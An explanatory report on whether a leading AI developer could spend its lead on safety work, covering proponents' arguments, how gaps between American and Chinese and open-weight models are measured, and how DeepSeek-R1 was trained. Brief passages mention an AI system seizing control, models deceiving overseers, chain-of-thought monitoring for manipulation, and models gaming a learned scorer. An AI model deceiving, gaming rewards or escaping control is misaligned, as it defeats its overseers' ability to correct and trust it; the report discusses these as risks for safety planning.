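# The shrinking lead available for safety work in frontier AI development

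## What was the plan to spend a lead on safety?

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. People in the field call these models and their developers the frontier. Staying at the frontier takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. From about 2017, many people who worried about where this work was heading came to hope that a careful developer would get ahead of the others and, when its systems became dangerous, use part of its lead to slow down and make them safe.

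The hope depends on solving a technical problem called alignment, which is making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compared the difficulty to chess: a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice struggles to spot a grandmaster's. A developer who judges a system by reviewing its work faces the novice's problem once the system is more capable than the developer. Anthropic wrote that no one knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless.

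Some of the work on this problem can't begin early. According to Anthropic's essay, many of the most serious faults may appear only in systems near human level, so researchers need such a system before they can study them. They then have to test the system, repair it and test it again, while the finished model earns nothing. The repair may also leave the model slower or weaker. The time, compute and performance that a developer gives up in this way are usually called the safety tax.

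A rival can skip the extra work that safety requires. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes the danger as a race to the bottom and draws on earlier work that treats it as a collective action problem. Every developer would be better off if all of them took care, but each believes it gains by cutting corners. A lead seems to offer one developer a way out that doesn't depend on the others. A lead here is the time, usually given in months, that a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. A developer with a long enough lead can do the extra safety work and still arrive first.

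### The argument and its arithmetic

Proponents of the plan seldom wrote down everything it assumes in one place. Set out as an argument, it runs like this:

1. A careful developer leads.
2. That developer can tell when its systems are becoming dangerous.
3. It is willing to slow down when that moment comes.
4. Its rivals stay behind while it does.
5. The time gained produces safety work, and developers use that work in the systems that matter.

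If all five premises hold, the first dangerously capable systems will come from a developer that has had time to make them safe. But the argument depends on every premise, and even if each is likely, they may well not all hold. For illustration, if each premise has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold is about one in three.

A developer that is six months ahead and pauses for four months is two months ahead when it resumes. Running at half speed for eight months uses up the same four months. People call this burning the lead. The spendable lead is the part that a developer can use for caution without being overtaken. In practice it is smaller than the whole lead, because no company knows exactly how far along its rivals are and a prudent one keeps some of its lead in reserve.

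All of this assumes that the rival's speed does not change, and much of what later went wrong with the plan stemmed from that assumption. A rival that sped up by half during the pause would cover six months of ground in four months and catch up just as the leader resumed work.

How much time a lead in resources provides depends on how fast the whole field is growing. The researcher Carl Shulman gave an example in 2023 while discussing regulation. If effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows fourfold a year, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's resources reaches the leader's present level in two years. Shulman put the figure at one to two years, or less if growth had accelerated by then. Faster progress therefore shortens a lead in time even when the ratio between the two developers' resources stays the same.

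### A lead over whom?

There are at least three kinds of lead, though writers on the subject often speak of "the lead" as if there were only one. A developer can have one kind without the others.

One company can lead another, and the argument above requires this kind of lead because the careful developer is a company that decides for itself whether to slow down. One country can also lead another, which in this debate nearly always means the United States over China. Finally, closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, can lead open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The lead over open-weight models determines how long the world has before anyone with suitable hardware can use a given capability. Losing that lead is hard to reverse, because a developer can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

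A hypothetical case shows why it matters whether the lead is a company's or a country's. Suppose American company A is one month ahead of American company B and nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer. A pauses for four months to work on safety. B overtakes it after one month and is three months ahead by the end of the pause. The American lead over China has fallen only from nine months to eight, but A has lost its lead and the frontier has hardly slowed. If A and B had both paused, the national lead would have fallen from nine months to five, and the frontier would have been delayed by four months. No single company can therefore spend a national lead on safety, so the companies would have to agree to pause together or a government would have to make them.

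### The plan in its proponents' words, 2017 to 2024

The reasoning appears early, in Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), a paper mainly about whether AI developers should publish their code and scientific ideas. Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought openness would do mostly good in the near term. He worried about the last stage before superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ only in compute and data, and the race becomes closer.

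He concluded that the leader loses two options. The first is pausing. If designing, installing and testing a method of control takes six months after the rest of the system works, he wrote, a team that does this work in a tight race may hand the lead to someone less careful. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. The second option is accepting a handicap. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with slack can choose the safe one.

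Bostrom's slides *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem* (January 2017) give rough estimates of the gap between the leader and its nearest follower: a couple of years with little openness, a few months with a lot of openness, and zero with complete openness. He put question marks after the first two, so they are guesses. His six months of control work would fit easily within a two-year lead but might not fit within a lead of a few months.

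Later versions of the plan tend to leave out two qualifications in Bostrom's paper. First, he thought the leader might need to use its lead to bring about enough global coordination to keep less safe systems from being launched or from winning out, because time alone would not stop a follower six months behind from catching up. That is a lot to ask of an AI company. Second, he saw that a lead long enough to permit a pause also makes it easier for a small group to monopolize the benefits of AI, which openness was supposed to prevent. Anyone who supports the plan therefore has to trust the leader to pursue that coordination and to share the benefits.

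In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI wrote that it feared late-stage development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

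Bostrom's leader needs rivals who stay behind, and in this clause a potential rival offers to do so. If every serious competitor made the same promise and kept it, a lead of a few weeks would be enough, since no one would use the leader's pause to pass it. But OpenAI kept the right to decide which project counts as value-aligned and how near it is to success, and two companies that each consider themselves the careful one will never trigger the clause. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough, which gave it a reason to race.

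OpenAI continued to cite the promise for some years. In 2019, when it set up a company that could take investors' money, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization even if investors received little or nothing. *Planning for AGI and beyond* mentioned the clause again in 2023, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not mention it. In the latter, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects periods in which the company will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That leaves room for a joint pause but does not commit OpenAI to give way to anyone.

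Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, argued for a place at the frontier on somewhat different grounds. The argument in its 2023 essay is mostly about research. Anthropic wrote that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how methods and faults change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, producing convincing evidence of that will probably require large models too. These are reasons to be at the frontier but not to lead it, since a company with no lead over its rivals could do all of this research. The essay is closer to the plan when it discusses the bad case, in which alignment proves close to impossible. Anthropic said its job would then be to sound the alarm and perhaps to help direct effort into safety research while AI progress halted. The plan assumes that a developer will know when danger is near, but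 Anthropic acknowledged that signs of being in the bad case "may be sudden and hard to spot".

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave one of the clearest statements of the plan in 2023. His "playbook" listed four kinds of useful work: alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and successful, careful AI projects. He suggested that a careful company with a lead of several months could set enormous numbers of its first roughly human-level systems to work on alignment research. If that proved impossible, it could use them to produce strong demonstrations of the danger. Bostrom's six months were six months of human engineering, but with AI systems doing the research, Karnofsky's months could contain far more labour. Karnofsky also disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic and held significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI,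 which is relevant because he was arguing for backing careful AI companies.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, worked through the same situation in a talk that year. He imagined a company called Magma that is close to building transformative AI. If Magma does nothing, someone else's system may cause a catastrophe. If it uses its own system to the full, that system may seize control. Magma's room for manoeuvre is its slack, and Shlegeris listed ways to spend it:

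- use less capable models than it could train, and pay more to get the same work out of them
- choose training methods that perform worse but give the model less reason to deceive
- pay for more testing and more alignment research
- keep its systems away from tasks where a single bad action would be a disaster

Most of the items on this list break down the performance handicap that Bostrom had described into routine decisions an engineering manager could make. Very few are pauses. Counting months of delay therefore understates what a lead is for, because a company can also use its lead by deliberately running systems that perform worse.

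When Shlegeris published the talk, he added that he saw something like a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover if companies followed a plan like this one and deployed transformative AI within ten years. He called that risk totally unacceptable and said he regretted having sounded so relaxed. He thought the plan suited dire circumstances, and he would have felt much safer if companies spread the automation of research and development over a decade instead of a year.

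In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, applied the argument to countries rather than companies in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on the coming decade of AI. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on competition with China, he wrote, "Every month of lead will matter for safety too", and argued that a tight race carries the greatest risks. He thought a lead of one to two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to get safety right and to steer through the volatile period around superintelligence, but that a lead of one to two months would not, even if the country finished first.

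Aschenbrenner's healthy lead depended on secrecy. He thought China had a clear path to being competitive unless American companies drastically improved their security, much as Bostrom had thought shared algorithms would close the gap. Aschenbrenner also expected open-weight models to fall behind. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades that as the essay's clearest miss and argues that it has underappreciated implications for the essay's geopolitical case. One is that if a model anyone can download stays close behind the frontier, securing American laboratories protects only the small gap between that model and the frontier.

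*Have we already lost* (2026), a retrospective on the AI safety plan as its author understood it in mid-2024, gives the first step as "buy time to burn", preferably through voluntary commitments to pause under stated conditions, together with government red lines. Winning the race by many months was a distant second choice. The next steps were to get useful work out of AI systems that were powerful but not too powerful, and to turn that work into technical and policy solutions. The author recalls that this final step received the least effort, and that many people hoped to "wing it". This was a serious gap, because extra time is useful only if someone knows what to do with it. A commenter fairly objected that the retrospective described the plan of one cluster of researchers, not of the whole field.

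### Does trying to lead speed up the race?

The oldest objection to the plan is that a careful company can lead only by building powerful AI quickly, which makes everyone else hurry too. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, which runs a forum where much of this debate took place, raised this objection when Anthropic's essay appeared. In a comment preserved in Andy Matuschak's reading notes on the essay, he worried that the company's plan amounted to "we are the good guys", and that it would do a lot of capabilities research, gain influence, and then be more careful than the others when it mattered.

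Anthropic anticipated the objection and accepted that it must avoid letting safety-minded research accelerate dangerous technology. But it argued that too much caution also has a downside, since it would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier and slow down research that Anthropic considered vital. Karnofsky added that most of the people pushing AI forward are not worried about catastrophe and will carry on regardless, so he argued that one more company need not change the pace by much.

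That argument is a reasonable defence of joining the race but a poor one of leading it. A company that is several months ahead has, almost by definition, moved the frontier further than it would otherwise have gone, so its effect on the pace is unlikely to be small.

Suppose a careful company advances the frontier by six months, then later spends its whole six-month lead on safety work before going further. Dangerous capability arrives when it would have anyway, but researchers have had a nearly dangerous system to study for the last six months, which are worth more to them than six months at the start. The trade is a good one if the company really does spend the lead this way and its rivals have not sped up in the meantime because they saw what was possible.

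Both conditions are doubtful. On the first, Karnofsky observed that until systems become truly dangerous, there is nearly always an argument for moving fast today in order to stay relevant and do good later. He knew of no failsafe way to decide how far to trust a company's leaders when they make this argument. On the second, critics of Aschenbrenner raised the same doubt about nations. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his account of a contest for national survival is performative, in that it is presented as a description of a dangerous world but helps to create that world. If American officials come to believe that every month of lead is decisive, Chinese officials may well conclude the same about their own programme, and neither government will want to spend a lead that both are fighting over.

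## How far apart are the leading AI developers now?

A developer can use only the lead it has for safety work, so the plan depends on how many months ahead the developer is, which nobody can observe directly. Evaluators estimate the lead from differences in test scores, and the estimate depends heavily on several choices they make. In spring 2026, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier on tests its developer had selected and about eight months behind on tests a US government body had selected.

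### Turning scores into months

The simplest way to measure a lead is to pick a level of capability and count the days between the first developer reaching it and a follower reaching it. This requires one scale for all models, and no single benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) can provide it for long. Strong models soon get nearly everything right on an old benchmark, and a new one is so hard that weak models get nearly everything wrong.

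The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time, based on which pupils answered which questions correctly. The ECI predicts a model's score on a benchmark as σ(a(θ − d)), where θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability needed to score 50%), a is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. Epoch AI fits θ, d and a together so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models can therefore be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by fixing Claude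 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. On 7 April 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.1, which Epoch AI scored at 149.94, just below GPT-5. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 20 April, scored 151.6. Moonshot thus reached GPT-5's level 256 days (a little over eight months) after OpenAI.

An estimate from one level is unreliable because a slightly different level can give a very different answer. Epoch AI therefore calculates the gap for each day, taking the follower's best model at the time and finding the last date on which the frontier was no better. Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released on 18 November 2025, was the first American model to score as high as Kimi K2.6, so the gap was five months on the day Kimi K2.6 came out. The day before, when GLM-5.1 was still the best open-weight model, the gap was more than eight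 months. The measured gap grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops sharply. This is why Epoch AI reports averages, and why news stories written on the day of a release tend to make the gap look small.

The size of the gap also depends on the rule for ties. GLM-5.1 scored 0.06 points below GPT-5, a difference far smaller than the error in either score. Counting the two models as equal reduces the gap on 19 April from eight months to five.

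### China and the open-weight models

Epoch AI found that American companies developed every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025, and that Chinese models trailed them by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Later American models kept their lead for less time. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed the score of OpenAI's o3 in January 2026, a little over nine months after o3's release.

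Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models are lower, with an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. This is surprising given the seven-month lag for China, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. American open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama series, explain some of the difference because they count only in the open-weight comparison. The rule for ties probably explains much of the rest. Epoch AI's comparison with China treated scores within one point of each other as equal. Its open-weight study used a more lenient rule, which counted a follower as having caught up unless the older closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the four months became six. The figures for China and for open-weight models therefore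 don't show that the lag fell from seven months to four.

The US government's estimate is longer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it similar to GPT-5, which puts it about eight months behind. CAISI also used a form of item response theory, fitted to 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results. On its scale, GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, had roughly twelve times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

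Moonshot then announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said American executives and officials had taken comfort in estimates of a 6-to-12-month lead, and declared that commanding lead gone. The researcher Nathan Lambert was more measured, writing in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* that he thought the gap had shortened from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

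The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated how far Kimi K3 was behind the US frontier on two scales. It was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, based on a preliminary score of 155.5. Kimi K3 was very good at coding and agent tasks (in which a model acts on its own over many steps), which made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time. In advanced mathematics, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

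Estimates from autumn 2026 are no closer together. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November that American companies were 6 to 12 months ahead of China. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University as putting the lead at two to three months. The two men's estimates may differ partly because Amodei knows how good Anthropic's unreleased models are.

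The gap also varies with the skill. Evaluators measure hacking ability separately because defenders need to know how long they have to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag of leading open-weight models behind the frontier at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The low end of the mid-2026 range comes from narrow tasks, and the high end comes from a smaller set of simulated attacks on whole networks.

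Those results compare open-weight models with closed ones from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded. Kimi K3 did not match them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack, while the best American models got past step 28. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best American models did so on about 20. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that by October the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. UK AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so this doesn't prove that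 the gap has widened again, but the narrowing UK AISI found may have stopped.

### The gaps among American companies

An American company's nearest rival is usually another American company, and the fixed-level method also works for comparing these companies, using Epoch AI's scores. The table shows how many days after the first company each of the others reached a given level.

| ECI level | First reached | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Meta |
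|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 7 August 2025 | 0 | 103 | 182 | 244 |
| 153 | 18 November 2025 | 23 | 0 | 79 | 141 |
| 155 | 5 February 2026 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 62 |

The fall in the last two columns overstates how much the gap narrowed. Anthropic cleared all three levels with one model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Meta did the same with Muse Spark, so their delays were bound to shrink as the level rose. Anthropic had also come within about a tenth of a point of 150 in November 2025. The nearest rival's delay is a more useful measure, and it fell from 103 days at 150 to 23 days at 153 and zero at 155. The leader also changed each time, from OpenAI at 150 to Google at 153, and then to OpenAI and Anthropic, which reached 155 on the same day. The scores have error margins of around three points or more, so a one-point difference between two of these companies means very little.

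OpenAI and Anthropic were still level in the autumn. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top ECI score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 166, was closer to the frontier than any Gemini model since February. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its index, on which Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra 57, Gemini 4 Argon 50 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 46. Google was therefore closer to Moonshot than to OpenAI on that index. The American lead in late 2026 is largely held by OpenAI and Anthropic.

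They also release models very often. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis calculated in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that one of the two had released a model every 51 days on average since late 2025. The average interval between frontier releases was 213 days up to 2024 and 120 days after that. If one company skips a release or two, the other will probably pass it within a few months.

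Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the best recent candidate for a real lead by one company. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April. It has no official ECI score, but scaling01 converted Anthropic's own figures to about 161, with a range of 158 to 166. On 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158, and a Pro version that scored 159. OpenAI therefore released a model of roughly similar measured capability 58 days after Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview. The real gap was probably smaller, because OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 for some time before releasing it.

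Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the lead that either OpenAI or Anthropic could use for safety work is more likely to be weeks than months.

### Why the estimates disagree

One reason is that developers know what is in the public tests and can train a model on tasks that closely resemble them. The model's score then rises by more than its general ability. A held-out test, whose questions or answers stay private, is harder to prepare for. For example, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and Opus 60%. DeepSeek had reported results that put its model on a par with Opus 4.6, which was then about two months old.

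Artificial Analysis saw something similar in October, when it revised its index to base 60% of the score on private test sets or held-out answers. The gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. The revision also changed several of the tests, so keeping tests or answers private may not explain the whole increase. Still, Epoch AI acknowledges that the ECI may underestimate how far open-weight models lag because it draws heavily on public benchmarks.

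Percentage gaps in model scores are also hard to reconcile with estimates in months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's comparison of the best American and Chinese models for the first half of the year. The gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. China Daily put it at about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the gap at 9.3% in January 2024 and 1.7% in February 2025. Its 2026 edition put it at 2.7% in March 2026 and called it "effectively closed". Weeks later, CAISI estimated the gap at eight months.

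A percentage gap between scores doesn't measure how far apart models are in time. In late April 2026 the best American ECI score was 159.4 and the best open-weight score was 151.6, a gap of about 5%. Subtracting 100 from every score would make the gap 13% without changing anything about the models. On tests with a maximum score, the gap also tends to shrink as all models approach the top. If one model scores 95% and another 92%, the scores differ by about 3%, but the weaker model fails 8 tasks in every hundred while the stronger fails 5.

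Almost every estimate of the gap counts from the day a model became public, but companies use their models internally before that, when outsiders can't test them. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release. They estimate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5 but 142 days after Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview.

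Moonshot also had Kimi K3 before the public did, so the whole of that delay can't be added to the American lead. The lead between internal models equals the lead between released models plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower held back its own. If the leader waits 114 days and the follower waits 30, the internal lead is 84 days longer than the lead between releases. scaling01 thought that more thorough safety testing by American companies might add about a month. The internal lead is the one that matters for the plan, because a dangerous system is dangerous to its developer before anyone else can use it. Unfortunately, nobody can measure it, since no company knows what its rivals have in house.

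The last source of disagreement is whether the lead is measured forward or backward in time. A lead, as defined earlier, is the time a follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. Nearly all published figures instead give the time since the leader had the follower's present capability. The first is the gap in points divided by the follower's rate of improvement, and the second is the same gap divided by the leader's rate, so they are equal only if both developers improve at the same rate.

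In July scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining about 18 ECI points a year, excluding Mythos, and Moonshot about 14. In early 2026 open models trailed closed ones by an average of eight points. At those rates, a leader eight points ahead was at the follower's current level about five months ago, and the follower will need about seven months to reach the leader's current level. The same analysis gave central forecasts of roughly 9 to 11 months for Chinese developers to match Mythos Preview, about twice the backward-looking gap for Kimi K3. These forecasts assume that past trends continue, so a developer that speeds up would catch up sooner.

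All these scales also average over many skills, though one skill may matter far more than the rest. For the plan, that skill is AI research, because a model that is good at it can help its developer extend the lead. Two developers could score the same on a general index even though one has a model that is better at AI research and is about to pull ahead. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that AI research skills are becoming harder to measure.

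### Has the lead shrunk?

Some of the strongest evidence that the lead has shrunk comes from Cloutier and colleagues, who divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning models and agents. For each era, they picked the benchmarks people cared about at the time and measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model. The time roughly halved from each era to the next. But three eras are very few data points, and the choice of benchmarks was partly subjective. Kimi K3 also scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on their composite, though they still prefer Fable for their own daily work.

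The table shows earlier and later results from the same evaluator, which avoids most of the problems of comparing results from different methods.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a Chinese model to pass a leading OpenAI model on the ECI (Epoch AI) | 14 months (GPT-4) | 8 months (GPT-5) |
| Open-weight lag on the ECI (Epoch AI) | 3 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
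| Open-weight lag on cyber tests (UK AISI) | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (mid-2026) |
| Time for open-weight models to match the first closed model of an era (Cloutier and colleagues) | 8.5 months (reasoning) | 4.8 months (agents) |
| US lead over China in scores (Bloomberg Intelligence) | 10% to 15% (average to spring 2026) | 3% (autumn 2026) |
| US lead over China in scores (Stanford) | 1.7% (February 2025) | 2.7% (March 2026) |

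The lead over China was more than a year in 2023 and has since shrunk. Much of the narrowing seems to have happened by January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. Lambert described Kimi K3 as the closest open models had come to the frontier since R1, which implies the gap widened again in between. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the open-weight gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months.

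Whether the gap between American and Chinese models has kept shrinking since early 2025 depends on the measure. Chinese developers narrowed it considerably on public benchmarks in the summer and autumn of 2026, particularly on those for coding and agents. Epoch AI's open-weight lag did not shrink between its two studies, but the second ended in May, too early to include Kimi K3. Chinese models remain well behind on private tests, and no evaluator has published a long enough series of private results to show a trend. A reasonable estimate of the gap between released American and Chinese models in late 2026 is three to eight months, with the lower figures coming mostly from tests that developers can prepare for. Most of that range is well below Aschenbrenner's one to two years.

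The lead among American companies was smaller to begin with. At the three ECI levels above, the nearest rival was at most about three and a half months behind, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been almost level for much of 2026.

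## What did DeepSeek-R1 show in January 2025?

On 20 January 2025, the Hangzhou AI company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on hard problems in mathematics and programming. OpenAI had previewed o1 four months earlier and kept its method secret. DeepSeek published its own method with the model. Using a lead for safety work depends on rivals staying behind while the leader slows down. OpenAI had not slowed down, yet a rival with fewer chips came close in four months, less than the six months Bostrom had allowed for control work.

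### What OpenAI disclosed and what it kept back

o1 was a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long series of intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before it answers. OpenAI, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), announced it on 12 September and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States, o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 9%.

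OpenAI's announcement of o1 contained two facts useful to a competitor. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. OpenAI had also found that o1's scores kept rising as it put more compute into this training and gave the model more time to think.

OpenAI did not publish the algorithm or the training problems. It also hid the raw chains of thought and showed users a summary. For safety, OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor the chains for signs of manipulation, which meant not training them to look acceptable, and it didn't want users to see unfiltered reasoning. It also cited "competitive advantage" as a reason. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that he found it frustrating to pay for reasoning he couldn't see.

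DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. DeepSeek (2026) lists an earlier preview, R1-Lite, on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview. A new base model, V3, followed on 26 December.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model was trained, and a later version, published in Nature in September 2025, adds costs and details of the data. Guo and colleagues started with V3-Base, a model trained to predict text on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers often teach such a model to reason by training it on worked solutions written by people. Guo and colleagues suspected that human solutions would limit the model, so they left them out of an experiment called R1-Zero.

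R1-Zero learned only from problems whose answers a program can check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the program rewarded the correct ones. It compared mathematical answers with the known solution and ran code against a set of tests. A second reward, with equal weight, was for keeping the reasoning separate from the final answer. Neither reward depended on how the model reasoned.

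The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares each answer with the other 15. An answer's advantage is A = (r − m)/s, where r is its reward and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all 16 rewards. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. Then m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write the right answers and less likely to write the wrong ones, within limits on how much it can change in one step. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

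The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve some of the problems. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters made no real progress on the AIME, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The method worked with V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. In 10,400 training steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the score OpenAI had announced for o1 in September. Nobody had shown the model how to check its work, but words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common in its answers.

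R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. It was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an answer. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base in four further stages, with these AIME scores after each:

1. Training on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning (59.0%)
2. Reinforcement learning as in R1-Zero, with an added reward for staying in one language (74.0%)
3. Training on about 800,000 samples, which combined the model's own best answers with material on writing and other general tasks (78.1%)
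4. A second round of reinforcement learning, in which trained models also scored answers for helpfulness and safety (79.8%)

The four stages together added only two points to R1-Zero's AIME score, but they improved how well the model followed ordinary requests much more. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 25% to 88%. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that DeepSeek could bring in the trained scorers only once the reasoning was secure. Even then, DeepSeek used them for just the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because a model that trains against such a scorer for long learns to raise its score without getting better at the task.

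DeepSeek also used the 800,000 samples to train six smaller open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME after distillation. A model of the same size scored only 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. So a company that could not have trained R1 itself could download a small model that scored within two points of o1's September result.

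### The scores and the bill

The table compares R1 with o1 on some of the tests that Guo and colleagues report.

| Test | o1 (17 December 2024 version) | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2061 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
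| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 matched o1 in competition mathematics and nearly matched it in competitive programming, but was well behind on factual recall. It matched a five-week-old version of o1 on the AIME, but was more than four months behind on GPQA Diamond, where it scored below the 73.3% that OpenAI reported for o1-preview in September.

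DeepSeek had trouble using o1 from mainland China, so it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, and the two models were not tested under identical conditions. Some test questions may also have leaked into R1's training data. DeepSeek removed about six million overlapping texts in mathematics alone but acknowledged that its filter could not catch paraphrases. But four days after its release, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models, once the site had adjusted for writing style.

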